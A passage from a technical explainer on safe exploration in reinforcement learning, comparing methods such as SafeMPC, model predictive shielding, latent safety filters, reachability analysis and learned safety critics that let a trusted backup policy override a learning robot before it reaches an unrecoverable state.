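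Every ellipsoid in the chain must satisfy the safety constraints, and the last must lie inside a region where a backup controller can keep the system indefinitely. SafeMPC carries out only the first action of the plan and then plans again. If it finds no new plan that meets these conditions, it finishes the previous one and hands over to the backup controller. Pek and Althoff use the same reasoning by induction for cars.

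Koller and colleagues tested SafeMPC on a simulated pendulum that has to stay upright, with a motor too weak to hold it beyond a certain angle. They deliberately gave SafeMPC inaccurate equations, with too little mass and no friction, and 25 measurements from inside the safe region. In this experiment they could reset the pendulum to any state, so SafeMPC repeatedly chose the state and action for which its model's predictions were most uncertain, provided it could find a verified way back.

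The first experiment compared plans of one to five steps. With one step, SafeMPC could go only one step outside the safe region and soon stopped learning much. Four steps worked best. With five, the last ellipsoid was at first so large that the system was too cautious to explore effectively. Four steps also worked best in a second experiment, which had no resets. Both experiments used β = 2 instead of the theoretical value, so they show how the method explores but do not test the probability in its proof.

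### Checking the model against new measurements

An error bound can become wrong soon after engineers calculate it, so Fisac and colleagues keep comparing the model with what the quadrotor does. They subtract the predicted acceleration from the measured one to get a new measurement of the disturbance. A Gaussian process then gives the probability that the disturbance at the current state is still within the assumed bound. If that probability falls below a threshold, the trusted policy takes over, even when the quadrotor is well inside the region calculated to be safe under the model. The comparison has to be quick because recalculating that region can take from seconds to minutes.

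In one experiment, a quadrotor followed a target height that alternated between the middle of a room and a point close to the floor. It began with the disturbance bound of ±1.5 m/s². After 10 seconds of flight, the system spent about two seconds calculating a new 95% bound from the data. Ten seconds of data was too little, and the new safe region was too large. The live comparison caught this error when the quadrotor measured disturbances near the edge of the new bound, and the trusted policy intervened several times to keep the quadrotor away from the floor. With 20 seconds of data, the system calculated a smaller region, and these interventions stopped.

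In another experiment, Fisac and colleagues switched on a fan near the floor that blew at a lighter quadrotor. Without the live comparison between measurements and model, the quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly. With it, the trusted policy took over when the two stopped matching, and the quadrotor stayed out of the airflow for the rest of the flight.

These flights used a simplified version of the comparison based only on the present state, so its guarantee is local. The fan's effect grew as the quadrotor descended, which provided some warning, but a disturbance that arrived suddenly at full strength might leave no time to react. The safety calculation works on a grid of states, which was practical here because the model has only two variables, height and vertical speed.

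### Models learned from camera images

When there is no usable equation for how objects move, as with sweets sliding out of a bag, researchers train a neural network called a *world model*. It compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, the *latent*, and predicts how an action will change the latent. A *latent safety filter* runs the recovery check on these numbers.

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, train a classifier that gives each latent state z a score ℓ(z), which is negative if the corresponding image shows a failure. They then learn a safety value V that satisfies V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max V(z′)}, where z′ is the predicted next latent state and the maximum is over the available actions. V is the lowest score the robot will get if it always acts as safely as it can, so a negative V means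 that failure is unavoidable. The same training produces the trusted policy, which picks the action that leads to the highest V. The filter overrides the learner when V at the predicted next latent state falls to a small positive margin. Because the check and the trusted policy come from the same model, an error in that model can affect both.

In a simulated driving task, the trusted policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of the 250 starting states where this was possible. A version with access to the car's true position avoided it from 246. In a simulated task in which a robot arm had to lift a block without toppling its neighbours, the filter cut failures from 36% to 20% of 50 runs. On a real arm with a badly trained policy for picking up an open bag of sweets, the filter reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6%, but the arm still spilled sweets in about a quarter of the 15 runs.

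Gaps in the training data distorted the results. When Nakamura and colleagues removed all right turns from the car's data, the filter erred on the side of caution, rating states as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a collision. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows an error in the unsafe direction. Its world model had no data from inside one dangerous region, and when a simulated car entered that region, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place.

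The UNISafe filter uses an ensemble and treats any prediction as a failure if the ensemble's members disagree too much. In a test with 1,000 starting positions, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three.

| Filter | Runs that failed | Runs left unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Without the uncertainty test | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 8% | 38% |

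UNISafe halved the failures but overrode more than a third of the actions. Seo and colleagues set its threshold by *conformal prediction*, which uses held-out data to keep a chosen kind of error below a chosen rate. Their held-out data contained only familiar situations, so the guarantee limits false alarms but not missed dangers. In a driving test, raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states that the filter detected from 95% to 43%.

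The models in an ensemble can also all make the same error. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, added a slippery zone to a simulated driving task that made the car go 1.5 times as fast as in training. Ensemble disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside it, and the car crashed under UNISafe. It also crashed under the method from *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026), which adjusts the override threshold during operation. That method measures whether its learned safety values are consistent with one another, which they can be even when the model they were learned from is wrong.

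Cao and Bansal instead compare each predicted latent with the latent computed from the next camera image, much as Fisac and colleagues compare accelerations. The recent errors set a radius around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest safety value it can find within that radius. In the slippery zone, this made the trusted policy take over early enough to avoid the obstacle.

They also made 480 runs with a real robot arm that replayed recorded movements to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the camera images arrived late, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best competing filter. However, their method has no formal safety guarantee and can react only after a prediction has gone wrong.

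A latent may also leave out the danger altogether. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) simulated a ball in a maze with a block in its way and braking as the trusted policy. The scenes in each of 600 pairs differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was safe in one and unsafe in the other. A filter that used the world model's own latent gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair, although the block was visible in the images.

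Mootz and colleagues had calibrated this filter to accept about 2% of unsafe actions, and it did so overall, but it accepted 15% of the actions that were unsafe because of the block. It also refused 30% of the safe ones. A filter with a separate image encoder, trained only on safety labels, accepted 3% and refused 16%. The ball reached 72% of the reachable goals with this second filter, compared with 39% with the first. A filter with an acceptable average error rate can therefore have a much higher rate for one kind of danger. The study covers a single simulated maze, and the calibration applies to random actions like those in the data, not to the actions a planner would choose.

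Sometimes the camera does not record the relevant fact. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of temperature in cooking. World models that also used touch or heat sensors made a real robot arm safer in cooking tasks, though more cautious.

### The model needs data that only exploration can provide

A better model would let the check approve more actions, but the data needed to improve the model come from exploration that the check must first approve using the current one. The studies of latent filters mostly avoided this problem because their failures did little damage. Nakamura and colleagues' training data for the arm included 150 demonstrations that spilled sweets, and Seo and colleagues included 90 failed attempts at the block-stacking game Jenga. Collecting that many failures is not feasible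 for helicopters, because it would mean crashing them.

The usual solution is to start in a small region where the trusted policy is safe even if the model is poor, and expand from there. Each measurement reduces the uncertainty nearby, so actions slightly further out can pass the check, and taking them provides the next measurements. The rover in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* expands its map this way.

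The platform robot could begin by braking from 2 m/s, which takes 1.7 m with the weakest plausible brakes. If these tests narrow the range of possible deceleration from 1.2–2 m/s² to 1.7–1.9 m/s², stopping from 4 m/s takes at most 4.7 m, and the check can approve holding speed with 6 m left. This works only if braking at 2 m/s is a good guide to braking at 4 m/s. If the designers doubt that, the robot can test 2.5 m/s next, then 3 m/s, and so on.

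The known region expands more slowly when the system can plan only a short way beyond it, as SafeMPC did with one-step plans, or when predictions are too uncertain for long plans. In their experiment, Koller and colleagues found that longer plans became more productive as data accumulated, and they suggest lengthening the plan when learning levels off.

A robot cannot fill some gaps in its environment model while staying inside the safe region. Suppose it never has more than 6 m of room to stop, and braking at lower speeds gives no information about braking at 4 m/s. With the weakest plausible brakes, it would need 6.7 m to stop from 4 m/s, so the check never lets it reach that speed, even though its brakes may be able to stop it in 4 m. The designers then have to collect the data where a failure does no harm. Fisac and colleagues describe earlier projects that did this by flying a quadrotor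 inside a safety net and practising car slides on an empty test track.

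## Judging whether an action can be recovered from

An environment model predicts the next state, but the recovery check also needs an exact definition of recovery and a way to test for it before the next action is due. Recovery could mean that the trusted policy can restore safety, that some policy can, or that the agent can return to where it started.

### What "recoverable" means

When the system takes action u in state x, it moves to state f(x, u). Starting from x, the trusted policy takes the system through states x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, with x₀ = x. State x is *recoverable* if some xₖ is in the resting set and none of the states from x₀ to xₖ is a failure state. An action u is recoverable in state x if f(x, u) is a recoverable state. The path only has to reach the resting set once, because the trusted policy can keep the system there indefinitely.

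A looser standard accepts a state if at least one policy could keep the system away from failure forever. These states form the *largest controlled-invariant set*. It contains no failure states, and every state in it has at least one action that keeps the system in the set. Hans and colleagues' supercritical states correspond to the states outside it.

From a recoverable state, the trusted policy's action leads to another recoverable state, and no recoverable state is a failure. The recoverable states therefore form a controlled-invariant set without failures, so the largest such set must contain them all.

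The reverse is not true, so the learner loses some safe exploration. Suppose the platform robot's brakes can slow it at 2 m/s², but its trusted policy brakes at only 1 m/s² so that the parcels don't topple. Stopping from 4 m/s then takes 8 m instead of 4 m. The highest speed from which the robot can stop is 29% lower under the trusted policy than under full braking at every distance from the edge. At 10 m, for example, it is 4.5 m/s instead of 6.3 m/s. The learner never explores the speeds in between, although hard braking would make them safe. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, describes the extreme case, a trusted policy that can only hold a robot at rest. The only recoverable states are then those at rest, so the robot never moves.

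The check has to test the policy that will actually take over, so designers can't regain this exploration by approving every action that stays within the largest controlled-invariant set. If the robot is 6 m from the edge and moving toward it at 4 m/s, hard braking would save it, but the override would brake gently and the robot would go over the edge at 2 m/s. To let the learner explore more, designers have to improve the override policy.

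### Getting back to the start

Moldovan and Abbeel define safety as the ability to return. Their agent explores until a recall at a random time, and a return policy then tries to bring it back to its home state. They call an exploration policy *δ-safe* if there is a single return policy for which

average probability of reaching home from the state at recall ≥ δ.

The average covers all the environments the agent considers plausible and all the states it might be in when recalled. For a helicopter learning to fly, this means it can land safely with probability δ whenever the experiment ends.

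A trusted policy can restore safety in a state that isn't recoverable. For example, if a rover can stand indefinitely at the bottom of a crater, a trusted policy that stops it there has restored safety. But if the walls are too steep to climb, the rover can never go home and its exploration is over. A state can also be recoverable even though the trusted policy would crash there, because another policy could bring the agent home.

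Moldovan and Abbeel simulated such a rover on real height data from a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. It could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. An ordinary explorer soon got stuck in a crater. With δ set to 0.98, the rover learned more than twice as much about the terrain as the ordinary explorer over 15,000 steps, measured by how much the uncertainty (entropy) of its height map fell. With δ at 0.70 it learned 11 times as much, but that setting allows up to a 30% chance that the rover cannot return. A safety constraint can therefore increase exploration, because an agent that traps itself stops learning.

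Searching for a return policy can take a lot of computation. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is *NP-hard*, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Their proof turns a standard logic puzzle into a maze whose gates are open or shut depending on unknown true-or-false values. The agent has a chance of getting back only if some combination of values solves the puzzle.

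Moldovan and Abbeel's practical algorithm replaces the uncertain environment with its average and subtracts a penalty for every uncertain transition. It first finds the best return policy under these penalties, then the best exploration policy whose penalised chance of return is still at least δ. The penalties make the algorithm cautious. In one small test map, it treated a 20% chance of getting stranded as about 40%. But when they used the average environment without the penalties, the Mars rover did as badly as with no safety constraint, even at a nominal δ of 0.98.

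Planning at δ = 0.98 took about 6 seconds a step on a map of 5,000 squares, compared with 1.6 seconds for ordinary exploration. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* offers similar guarantees of return with less computation.

Choosing a trusted policy in advance removes this search, because the check has only one policy to evaluate. It also avoids a practical objection to requiring a full return. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues argue against methods that train a policy to reset the robot, such as Leave No Trace, because going all the way back can be impractical or inefficient when a safe state is close by. Designers who worry about dead ends can leave them out of the resting set, so that driving into a crater fails the check unless the trusted policy can drive out again.

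### Simulating the recovery before each action

The most direct check follows the definition. Bastani's *model predictive shielding* runs these steps every time the learner proposes an action:

1. Use the model to predict the state that the action would lead to.
2. If the predicted state is in the resting set, approve the action. If it is a failure state, reject the action.
3. Otherwise, predict where the trusted policy would take the system in one more step, and go back to step 2 with that state.
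4. If the check has examined N states without reaching an answer, reject the action.

After a rejection, the trusted policy acts. When the platform robot proposes to hold its speed at 10 m from the edge and 4 m/s, the check predicts that it will reach 6 m at 4 m/s. The trusted policy, braking at 2 m/s², would then take the robot to 3 m and 2 m/s, and next to a standstill at 2 m. This last state is in the resting set, so the check approves the action after examining three states. With N = 2, the check would run out of steps and reject the action. A short limit can therefore make the check reject a recoverable action, but it cannot make the check approve an unrecoverable one. Bastani notes that designers can add a time limit for the same reason, as long as running out of time counts as a rejection.

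The proof of safety uses induction, like Pek and Althoff's proof for cars. The system starts in the resting set, and every later state is also recoverable because either the check has just simulated the recovery from it or the trusted policy has reached it along a recovery path already known to work.

This argument requires an exact, deterministic model. Bastani splits the trusted policy into a recovery policy, which tries to bring the system into the resting set, and an equilibrium policy, which keeps it there. Only the equilibrium policy must be proven to work in advance. The recovery policy can be an ordinary neural network, because the check simulates every recovery before the system depends on it.

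Bastani trains the recovery policy from states the learner actually reaches. The training procedure runs the learner for a random number of steps, discards the run if it has left the safe states, and otherwise rewards the recovery policy for reaching the resting set from the state where the learner stopped.

A balanced pole is in unstable equilibrium, so Bastani uses a linear controller and takes the region where that controller is proven safe as the resting set, as in the Simplex architecture. The proof covers systems with polynomial equations. For other systems, Bastani uses a polynomial approximation, which works in practice but removes the theoretical guarantee.

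Random disturbances invalidate the induction, since a gust can push the robot off the simulated path. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) therefore counts a state as recoverable if, with probability at least 1 − ε, the trusted policy stays safe at every step and ends in the resting set.

Their trusted policy plans a path to a nearby equilibrium and corrects its course at every step. The check simulates this recovery many times with random disturbances and draws a box around the states the runs reached at each step. It approves the action only if every box lies within the safe states and the last box also lies within the resting set. For example, if the platform robot's simulated stopping points vary by up to 0.5 m either way, the planned stop has to be at least 0.5 m from the edge.

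The boxes come from a limited number of simulated runs, so the check also has a small probability of approving an action it should reject. Li and Bastani can make this probability as small as they like by simulating more runs. However, they modify the method with heuristics to make it fast enough for real systems, and these heuristics break the guarantee, according to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026).

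### Computing the safe states in advance

*Reachability analysis* identifies the safe states before the system starts. In its simplest form, it divides the states into a grid and marks every state that is not a failure as safe. It then sweeps through the grid repeatedly, unmarking any state from which every action leads to an unmarked state. When a sweep changes nothing, the states still marked are the largest controlled-invariant set, to within the accuracy of the grid.

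Suppose the platform robot is 8 m from the edge and moving towards it at 6 m/s, and that a stop exactly at the edge counts as safe. Its best action is to brake, which leaves it 3 m from the edge at 4 m/s. Braking again brings it to the edge at 2 m/s, where every action takes it over. The first sweep removes this state at the edge, the second removes the state at 3 m and 4 m/s, and the third removes the state at 8 m and 6 m/s. If the robot started one metre farther back, it could just stop in time, and no sweep would remove its starting state.

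The calculation also produces a trusted policy, which is to take any action that leads to a remaining state. This policy can recover from every state that any policy could recover from. The recovery check becomes a table lookup. If disturbances have a known limit, each sweep can keep only the states with an action that works against every disturbance within that limit, as in Fisac and colleagues' worst-case analysis of the quadrotor.

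The drawback is the size of the grid. With 100 values for each variable, the platform robot's distance and speed give 10,000 states. A cart balancing a pole has four variables and 100 million states. A simulated hopping robot with 11 variables has 10²² states, and a table with four bytes for each would take 40 billion terabytes. Each added variable multiplies the work by 100, so the work grows exponentially with the number of variables.

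New surroundings make this worse. If an obstacle can be anywhere on the floor, its two coordinates become part of the state, and the cart's 100 million states turn into a trillion. Bastani's simulation avoids this problem because it follows only one path, with the obstacles that are actually there. The computation it needs depends on the length of the recovery, not the number of possible states.

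Some methods avoid the grid by enclosing all the reachable states in a simple shape such as a polytope. Each enclosure has to be slightly too large, and Bastani warns that for nonlinear systems the excess builds up quickly, so the proof can fail even when the system is safe. Nakamura and colleagues also avoid the grid, by training a neural network to estimate a safety value from camera images. The network approximates the same calculation, but without the guarantee.

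### Dividing a risk budget among the steps

When disturbances have no firm limit, every approved action carries some risk, and exploration repeats that risk thousands of times. In an example from Moldovan and Abbeel, two policies take the same action in the same state, but one can return home with probability 0.8 and the other is certain to end in a trap. They conclude that safety depends on which states the agent visits and how often. A check on one action at a time therefore needs a risk allowance for each step.

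The simplest way to set the risk limit for each step is to use the *union bound*, the rule that the probability of at least one of several things going wrong is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities. If designers accept a total risk of 1% over 1,000 steps, they can allow a risk of 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000, at each step.

Plain simulation can hardly verify an allowance as small as 1 in 100,000. The rule for testing a trusted policy divides 3 by the failure rate, so showing with 95% confidence that one action meets the allowance takes about 300,000 simulated recoveries without a failure. The check would have to repeat this at every step. Goodall gives 46,000 samples for the same allowance at 99% confidence, but the formula behind that figure yields about 460,000. The smaller number matches an allowance of 1 in 10,000.

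Designers need fewer simulations if they want to limit only the total risk, without making a claim about each action. An action causes harm only if it passes all n simulations and then fails in reality. If its true failure probability is p, the chance of this is p(1 − p)ⁿ. This product peaks at about 1/(2.7n), when p is about 1/n, because much riskier actions rarely pass every simulation and much safer ones rarely fail in reality. Keeping it below 1 in 100,000 takes about 37,000 simulations per step. A robot that makes ten decisions a second would still need 370,000 simulated recoveries every second.

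Such a robot completes 1,000 steps in 100 seconds. A three-hour training session contains up to 108,000 steps, which reduces the allowance to about 1 in 11 million and raises the 95% requirement to about 32 million simulations per step. These figures all assume an exact simulator.

An equal division is also wasteful, since a parked robot uses none of its allowance. One alternative is to keep a running total of what the learner has used, as Wendl and colleagues' method does with expected costs. For training with no fixed end, Goodall suggests allowances that shrink quickly enough for their sum to stay finite. With a 1% total, the suggested formula gives the thousandth step an allowance of about one in a billion.

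### Bounding the probability without sampling

Goodall's method calculates the spread of possible outcomes directly, so a smaller allowance doesn't increase computing time. It learns a Gaussian process model of the system from experience and uses a linear controller as the trusted policy.

A state is *ε-recoverable* if, with probability at least 1 − ε, the system stays safe and is in the resting set at some point while the learner takes one action and the trusted policy takes the next N. Taken literally, this definition would include a state already in the resting set even if the learner's action then took the system out of the set permanently. Goodall's algorithm avoids this by requiring the system to be in the resting set at the end of the prediction.

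Like Koller and colleagues' SafeMPC, the check predicts a chain of ellipsoids that must stay within the safe states and end in the resting set. It calculates each ellipsoid from the mean and covariance of the next state, which it treats as normally distributed. For a single limit, such as the maximum tilt of a pole, the predicted mean must be at least z standard deviations inside the limit. Allowing a 1 in 1,000 chance of crossing the limit requires a z of 3.1, and allowing 1 in 100,000 requires 4.3.

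Goodall's main theorem is a probabilistic version of Bastani's induction. If the system starts in a resting set that the trusted policy never leaves, and the allowances add up to ε, then the system stays safe for the whole period with probability at least 1 − ε. Applying it to a learned model takes three further assumptions:

- The system and the trusted policy respond smoothly, so a small change in the state cannot cause an arbitrarily large change in what follows.
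- The Gaussian process's error bounds are correct everywhere, which holds with probability 1 − δ.
- The true distribution of future states is close enough to normal that its mean and covariance describe it.

Goodall tested the last assumption by drawing 5,000 samples at each predicted step. The cart-pole mostly passed. In a task where a point must steer around an obstacle, 13 of 21 steps failed, including every step from the twelfth onwards. With so many samples, the test can detect small departures from a normal distribution, but even a small departure could matter for an allowance of 1 in 100,000, which depends on the extreme tails.

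The ellipsoids are also too small for the proof, which uses the claim that the ellipsoid contains the state with the stated probability. Goodall takes z from a one-dimensional normal distribution, where 3.7 standard deviations leave out 1 in 10,000. In four dimensions, an ellipsoid of that radius leaves out about 0.8%, and it would need a radius of about 4.9 to leave out 1 in 10,000. The smaller radius is still enough for a single limit at a single step.

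The method worked well in experiments once the model was accurate. At the end of training, Goodall measured no safety violations in any of ten simulated tasks, with five runs of each. Among methods with no violations, Goodall's had the highest average reward in seven tasks, including two ties. Its competitors in this comparison were model predictive shielding and an extension of it, which both had exact models and no noise. Two methods that only penalise violations during training earned more reward in several tasks but often broke the safety limits.

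However, violations occurred early in training because the Gaussian process was not yet calibrated. The guarantee therefore does not hold when the learner has the least data, unless designers first collect enough data another way.

The guarantee also weakens over a training run. For the cart-pole, Goodall reports a theoretical safety probability of at least 98%, which matches an allowance of 1 in 10,000 per step over one episode of 200 steps. After 50 such episodes, the allowances add up to 100%, so the bound no longer rules anything out. The measured results were much better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee them.

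The hopping robot's resting set was too small. Goodall built a linear controller that could keep the robot standing, but could verify only a tiny region around the upright position. The robot never fell and received the full reward for staying upright, but the trusted policy overrode the learner at every step. A safety score is therefore of little use without the share of steps on which the learner acted.

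Speed is another limit. Goodall reports that choosing an action for the cart-pole with a 20-step prediction takes about 1.7 seconds, compared with 36 seconds for 5,000 samples. A 1.7-second delay is acceptable in a simulator, which can be paused, but a real pole would probably fall in that time. Goodall expects the computation to become demanding for systems with more than about 20 variables.

### Learning to estimate the risk

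Thananjeyan and colleagues skip the prediction of intermediate states and train a neural network, the *safety critic*, to estimate the risk of an action directly. Let C(s) be 1 if state s breaks a safety constraint and 0 otherwise. The critic's estimate Q(s, a) should satisfy

Q(s, a) = C(s) + (1 − C(s)) × γ × the average of Q(s′, a′),

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The network learns this from recorded transitions. If a glass falls in one recording, the estimate rises for the moment just before the fall, then for the moment before that, until the critic rates the first careless push as risky.

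If Q(s, a) for the learner's proposed action is above a threshold ε, a recovery policy acts instead. This policy is also a neural network, trained to choose actions with a low Q. It has no resting set and is meant only to bring the risk back below ε.

The critic's estimate differs from recoverability in two ways. First, it predicts what will happen if the current learner and recovery policy keep acting together, not what will happen if the recovery policy takes over permanently. The estimate can therefore change whenever the learner changes. Second, Q is a probability only if γ is 1. With γ = 0.9, a certain crash 20 steps away has a Q of only 0.12, so a threshold of 0.2 would let the learner continue towards it.

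Thananjeyan and colleagues need examples of failure to train the critic before exploration starts. They suggest that a person can provide these gently, for instance by tipping a glass over slowly instead of knocking it off a table. They tested the method on six simulated tasks, including mazes and lifting one block out of a group without toppling the others, and on a real robot that had to reach a target using camera images. The method traded off successes against violations 2 to 80 times as efficiently as the next best method in simulation, and 12 times as efficiently on the real robot. These are ratios, so they don't mean that violations were rare.

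A critic can also give a confident but wrong estimate for an action unlike any in its data. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) address this with a critic that also estimates how well the data support its answer. For each action, the network outputs a risk estimate and three numbers that describe the evidence for it, and a short formula turns those numbers into an uncertainty. The recovery policy takes over if either the risk or the uncertainty reaches its threshold. Computing both takes one pass through one network, which takes 2.6 milliseconds on their robot, compared with 8.2 for an ensemble.

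Shithil and Liu trained learners on two simulated tasks and on a real robot arm that had to plug in a USB connector without pressing too hard or touching the rest of the circuit board. They counted unsafe events during training:

| Method | Block stack (simulated) | Nut on a peg (simulated) | USB connector (real robot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery policy | 270 | 450 | 56 |
| Standard critic, risk threshold only | 220 | 358 | 35 |
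| SEVI, risk threshold only | 234 | 360 | 32 |
| SEVI, risk or uncertainty | 154 | 310 | 15 |

All the versions with a recovery policy used the same one, so the differences come from the rule for overriding. Almost all of SEVI's advantage comes from the uncertainty test, since without it the new critic did no better overall than the standard one. The learner also performed better despite the extra caution, plugging in the connector in 83% of trials after training with the full method, compared with 68% with the standard critic.

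Fifteen unsafe events in a three-hour session is still far above a risk budget such as 1% for the whole run. Shithil and Liu chose a risk threshold of 0.65 for the USB task by testing the critic on 50 successful and 50 failed runs. The threshold separates runs that look like failures from runs that look like successes, but it does not limit the probability of harm. When they added unfamiliar objects or rearranged the cables, the critic detected 57% of unsafe runs, down from 82%. They state that the method gives no formal guarantee.

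### Choosing a method

A learned critic suits tasks in which a failure does little harm, such as dropping a nut, because it has to learn from failures and will not prevent all of them. Where a single failure would be irreversible, reachability analysis gives the learner the most freedom if the system has only two or three variables. With more variables, forward simulation is the simplest option if disturbances are small enough to cover with a fixed margin. With larger disturbances, the check has to bound the probability of failure at every step, and the available methods are either slow or rely on assumptions that are hard to confirm.

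| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a return (Moldovan and Abbeel) | Probabilities for all plausible environments | Return home with probability at least δ | About 6 s per step on a map of 5,000 squares |
| Forward simulation (Bastani) | An exact model without randomness, and a proven resting set | No failure states | At most N predicted steps per action |
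| Sampled simulation (Li and Bastani) | Known equations and a known distribution of disturbances | Recovery with probability 1 − ε, with a small chance that the check is wrong | Many simulated recoveries per action |
| Reachability analysis | A model with few variables, and limits on disturbances | No failure states under any disturbance within the limits | A table lookup per action, after a calculation that grows exponentially with the number of variables |
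| Analytic bounds (Goodall) | A calibrated Gaussian process, a linear trusted policy and a proven resting set | Total risk no greater than the sum of the allowances, if future states are nearly normally distributed | About 1.7 s per action for the cart-pole |
| Learned risk (Thananjeyan and colleagues; Shithil and Liu) | Recorded failures | None | 2.6 ms per action for the USB task |

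## When to override, and when to hand control back

In the worked examples so far, the trusted policy takes over the instant the check rejects an action, but real systems are slower. When the platform robot is 6 m from the edge and moving at 4 m/s, it needs 4 m to stop and has 2 m to spare. A half-second delay before the brakes engage uses up all 2 m.

Overriding earlier would leave time for the delay, but it would also keep the learner out of states it could have explored safely. Designers therefore need to know how long the delay is before deciding how early to override.

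### Allowing for delay

Sensor readings are old when they arrive, the computer needs time to run the recovery check, and the brakes need time to respond. If these delays add up to τ seconds and the robot keeps a steady speed v during them, then brakes at 2 m/s², it needs vτ + v²/(2 × 2) metres to stop. With 10 m to stop, a robot with no delay can travel at up to 6.3 m/s. Half a second of delay lowers that limit to 5.4 m/s, and a full second to 4.6 m/s.

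Assuming a steady speed during the delay before an override takes effect can underestimate the stopping distance. Suppose the learner is accelerating the robot at 2 m/s² when the check triggers an override. During a half-second delay, the robot goes from 4 to 5 m/s and covers 2.25 m, then needs another 6.25 m to stop. The total is 8.5 m, compared with 6 m at a steady speed.

To account for a known delay, the check can start from the last sensor reading, apply the commands already on their way to the motors, and simulate the recovery from the state in which the trusted policy would gain control. Only the unpredictable part of the delay needs a safety margin. If the delay varies between 0.3 and 0.5 s, for example, a robot moving at 4 m/s needs an extra 0.8 m.

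Some safety margins are accidental. The platform robot stops 2 m from the edge because it decides once a second, and one more second at full speed would leave it too little room to stop. If it decided ten times a second, it could hold its speed until it was exactly 4 m away and then stop right at the edge. Faster decisions give the learner more room, but designers then have to add a margin on purpose.

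### Avoiding rapid switching

A useful measure for deciding when to switch is the *time to spare*, which is how much longer the robot could hold its speed and still brake in time. It equals the distance left minus the stopping distance, divided by the speed. With 6 m left, a stopping distance of 4 m and a speed of 4 m/s, it is 0.5 s.

Suppose the robot decides ten times a second, and the trusted policy takes over whenever the proposed action would leave less than 0.5 seconds to spare. At 6 m and 4 m/s, the learner proposes to hold its speed, so the trusted policy brakes. Slowing down increases the time to spare, and after four steps of braking, holding speed passes the check. The learner holds its speed for one step, its next proposal fails, and the trusted policy brakes again. If the learner keeps proposing to hold its speed, it gets control back five times in 1.7 seconds, each time for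 a tenth of a second. This wears out the brakes, and the learner never keeps control long enough to try anything.

Separate thresholds for taking and returning control prevent this. Suppose the trusted policy still takes over at 0.5 s but keeps control until the robot has one second to spare. The robot then brakes for one second without interruption, until it is 3 m from the edge and moving at 2 m/s. The learner can hold that speed for half a second, the gap between the two thresholds, before the trusted policy takes over again. The gap does not make the robot less safe, because the check still tests every action the learner proposes. But the learner explores somewhat less, because the robot spends longer braking.

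The trusted policy must be able to reach the return threshold. A threshold on spare distance instead of spare time would not meet this requirement, because under full braking the distance left and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount. The robot would have 2 m to spare until it stopped, so a rule that waited for 3 m would never hand control back.

### What to do instead of the learner's action

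The simplest override runs the full recovery that the check has just simulated. Another option is the smallest correction, which picks the recoverable action closest to the one the learner proposed. If the robot is 6 m from the edge at 4 m/s, decides once a second, and the learner proposes holding speed, the smallest correction is to brake at about 0.9 m/s² instead of the full 2 m/s². One second later, the robot is 2.4 m from the edge at 3.1 m/s and needs all 2.4 m to stop. It must then brake fully and stops right at the edge, whereas the full recovery would have stopped it 2 m short. The smallest correction interferes least at each step but uses up all the room, so its safety depends on the margin built into the check.

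Neither option takes the task into account. If an obstacle stands between a robot and its goal, a trusted policy that only brakes will stop the robot in front of the obstacle. The learner then proposes to drive forward again, and the trusted policy stops the robot again.

Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keep the recovery check from Bastani's model predictive shielding but add a planner for when the learner's action fails it. The planner searches for a sequence of five actions that keeps the system in states from which the trusted policy could still recover. Among these sequences, it picks the one with the highest expected reward, adding the reward over the five steps to the learner's estimate of the reward after that. The system carries out the first action, then checks the learner's next proposal. If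 the search finds nothing, the trusted policy acts.

As long as the model is exact, a poor estimate from the learner can therefore waste time but cannot make the system unsafe. Early in training, some simulated agents got past the obstacles with the planner's help but then failed to head reliably for the goal, because the learner's estimates were still poor.

Banerjee and colleagues define an override's *recovery regret* as the reward lost by taking the replacement action instead of the best available one. They prove an upper bound on this loss that, with unlimited search, shrinks in proportion to γⁿ, where γ is the discount factor and n is the number of steps planned. With a discount factor of 0.99, planning five steps ahead lowers the bound by only 5%, so the argument for short plans depends on the experiments.

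The experiments covered 13 simulated tasks, eight of them with moving obstacles. In the hardest task, the agent had to pass through openings in two thick rotating walls around its goal. The table compares some of the results, averaged over five training runs.

| Task | Overrides per episode, plain recovery | Overrides per episode, planned recovery | Reward, plain | Reward, planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
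| Two thick walls, agent accelerates in any direction | 239.8 | 24.2 | −0.9 | 13.0 |
| Two thick walls, two-wheeled agent | 106.2 | 18.4 | 8.5 | 13.0 |
| Moving obstacles, two-wheeled agent | 144.9 | 105.2 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| One wall, agent accelerates in any direction | 0.2 | 0.1 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

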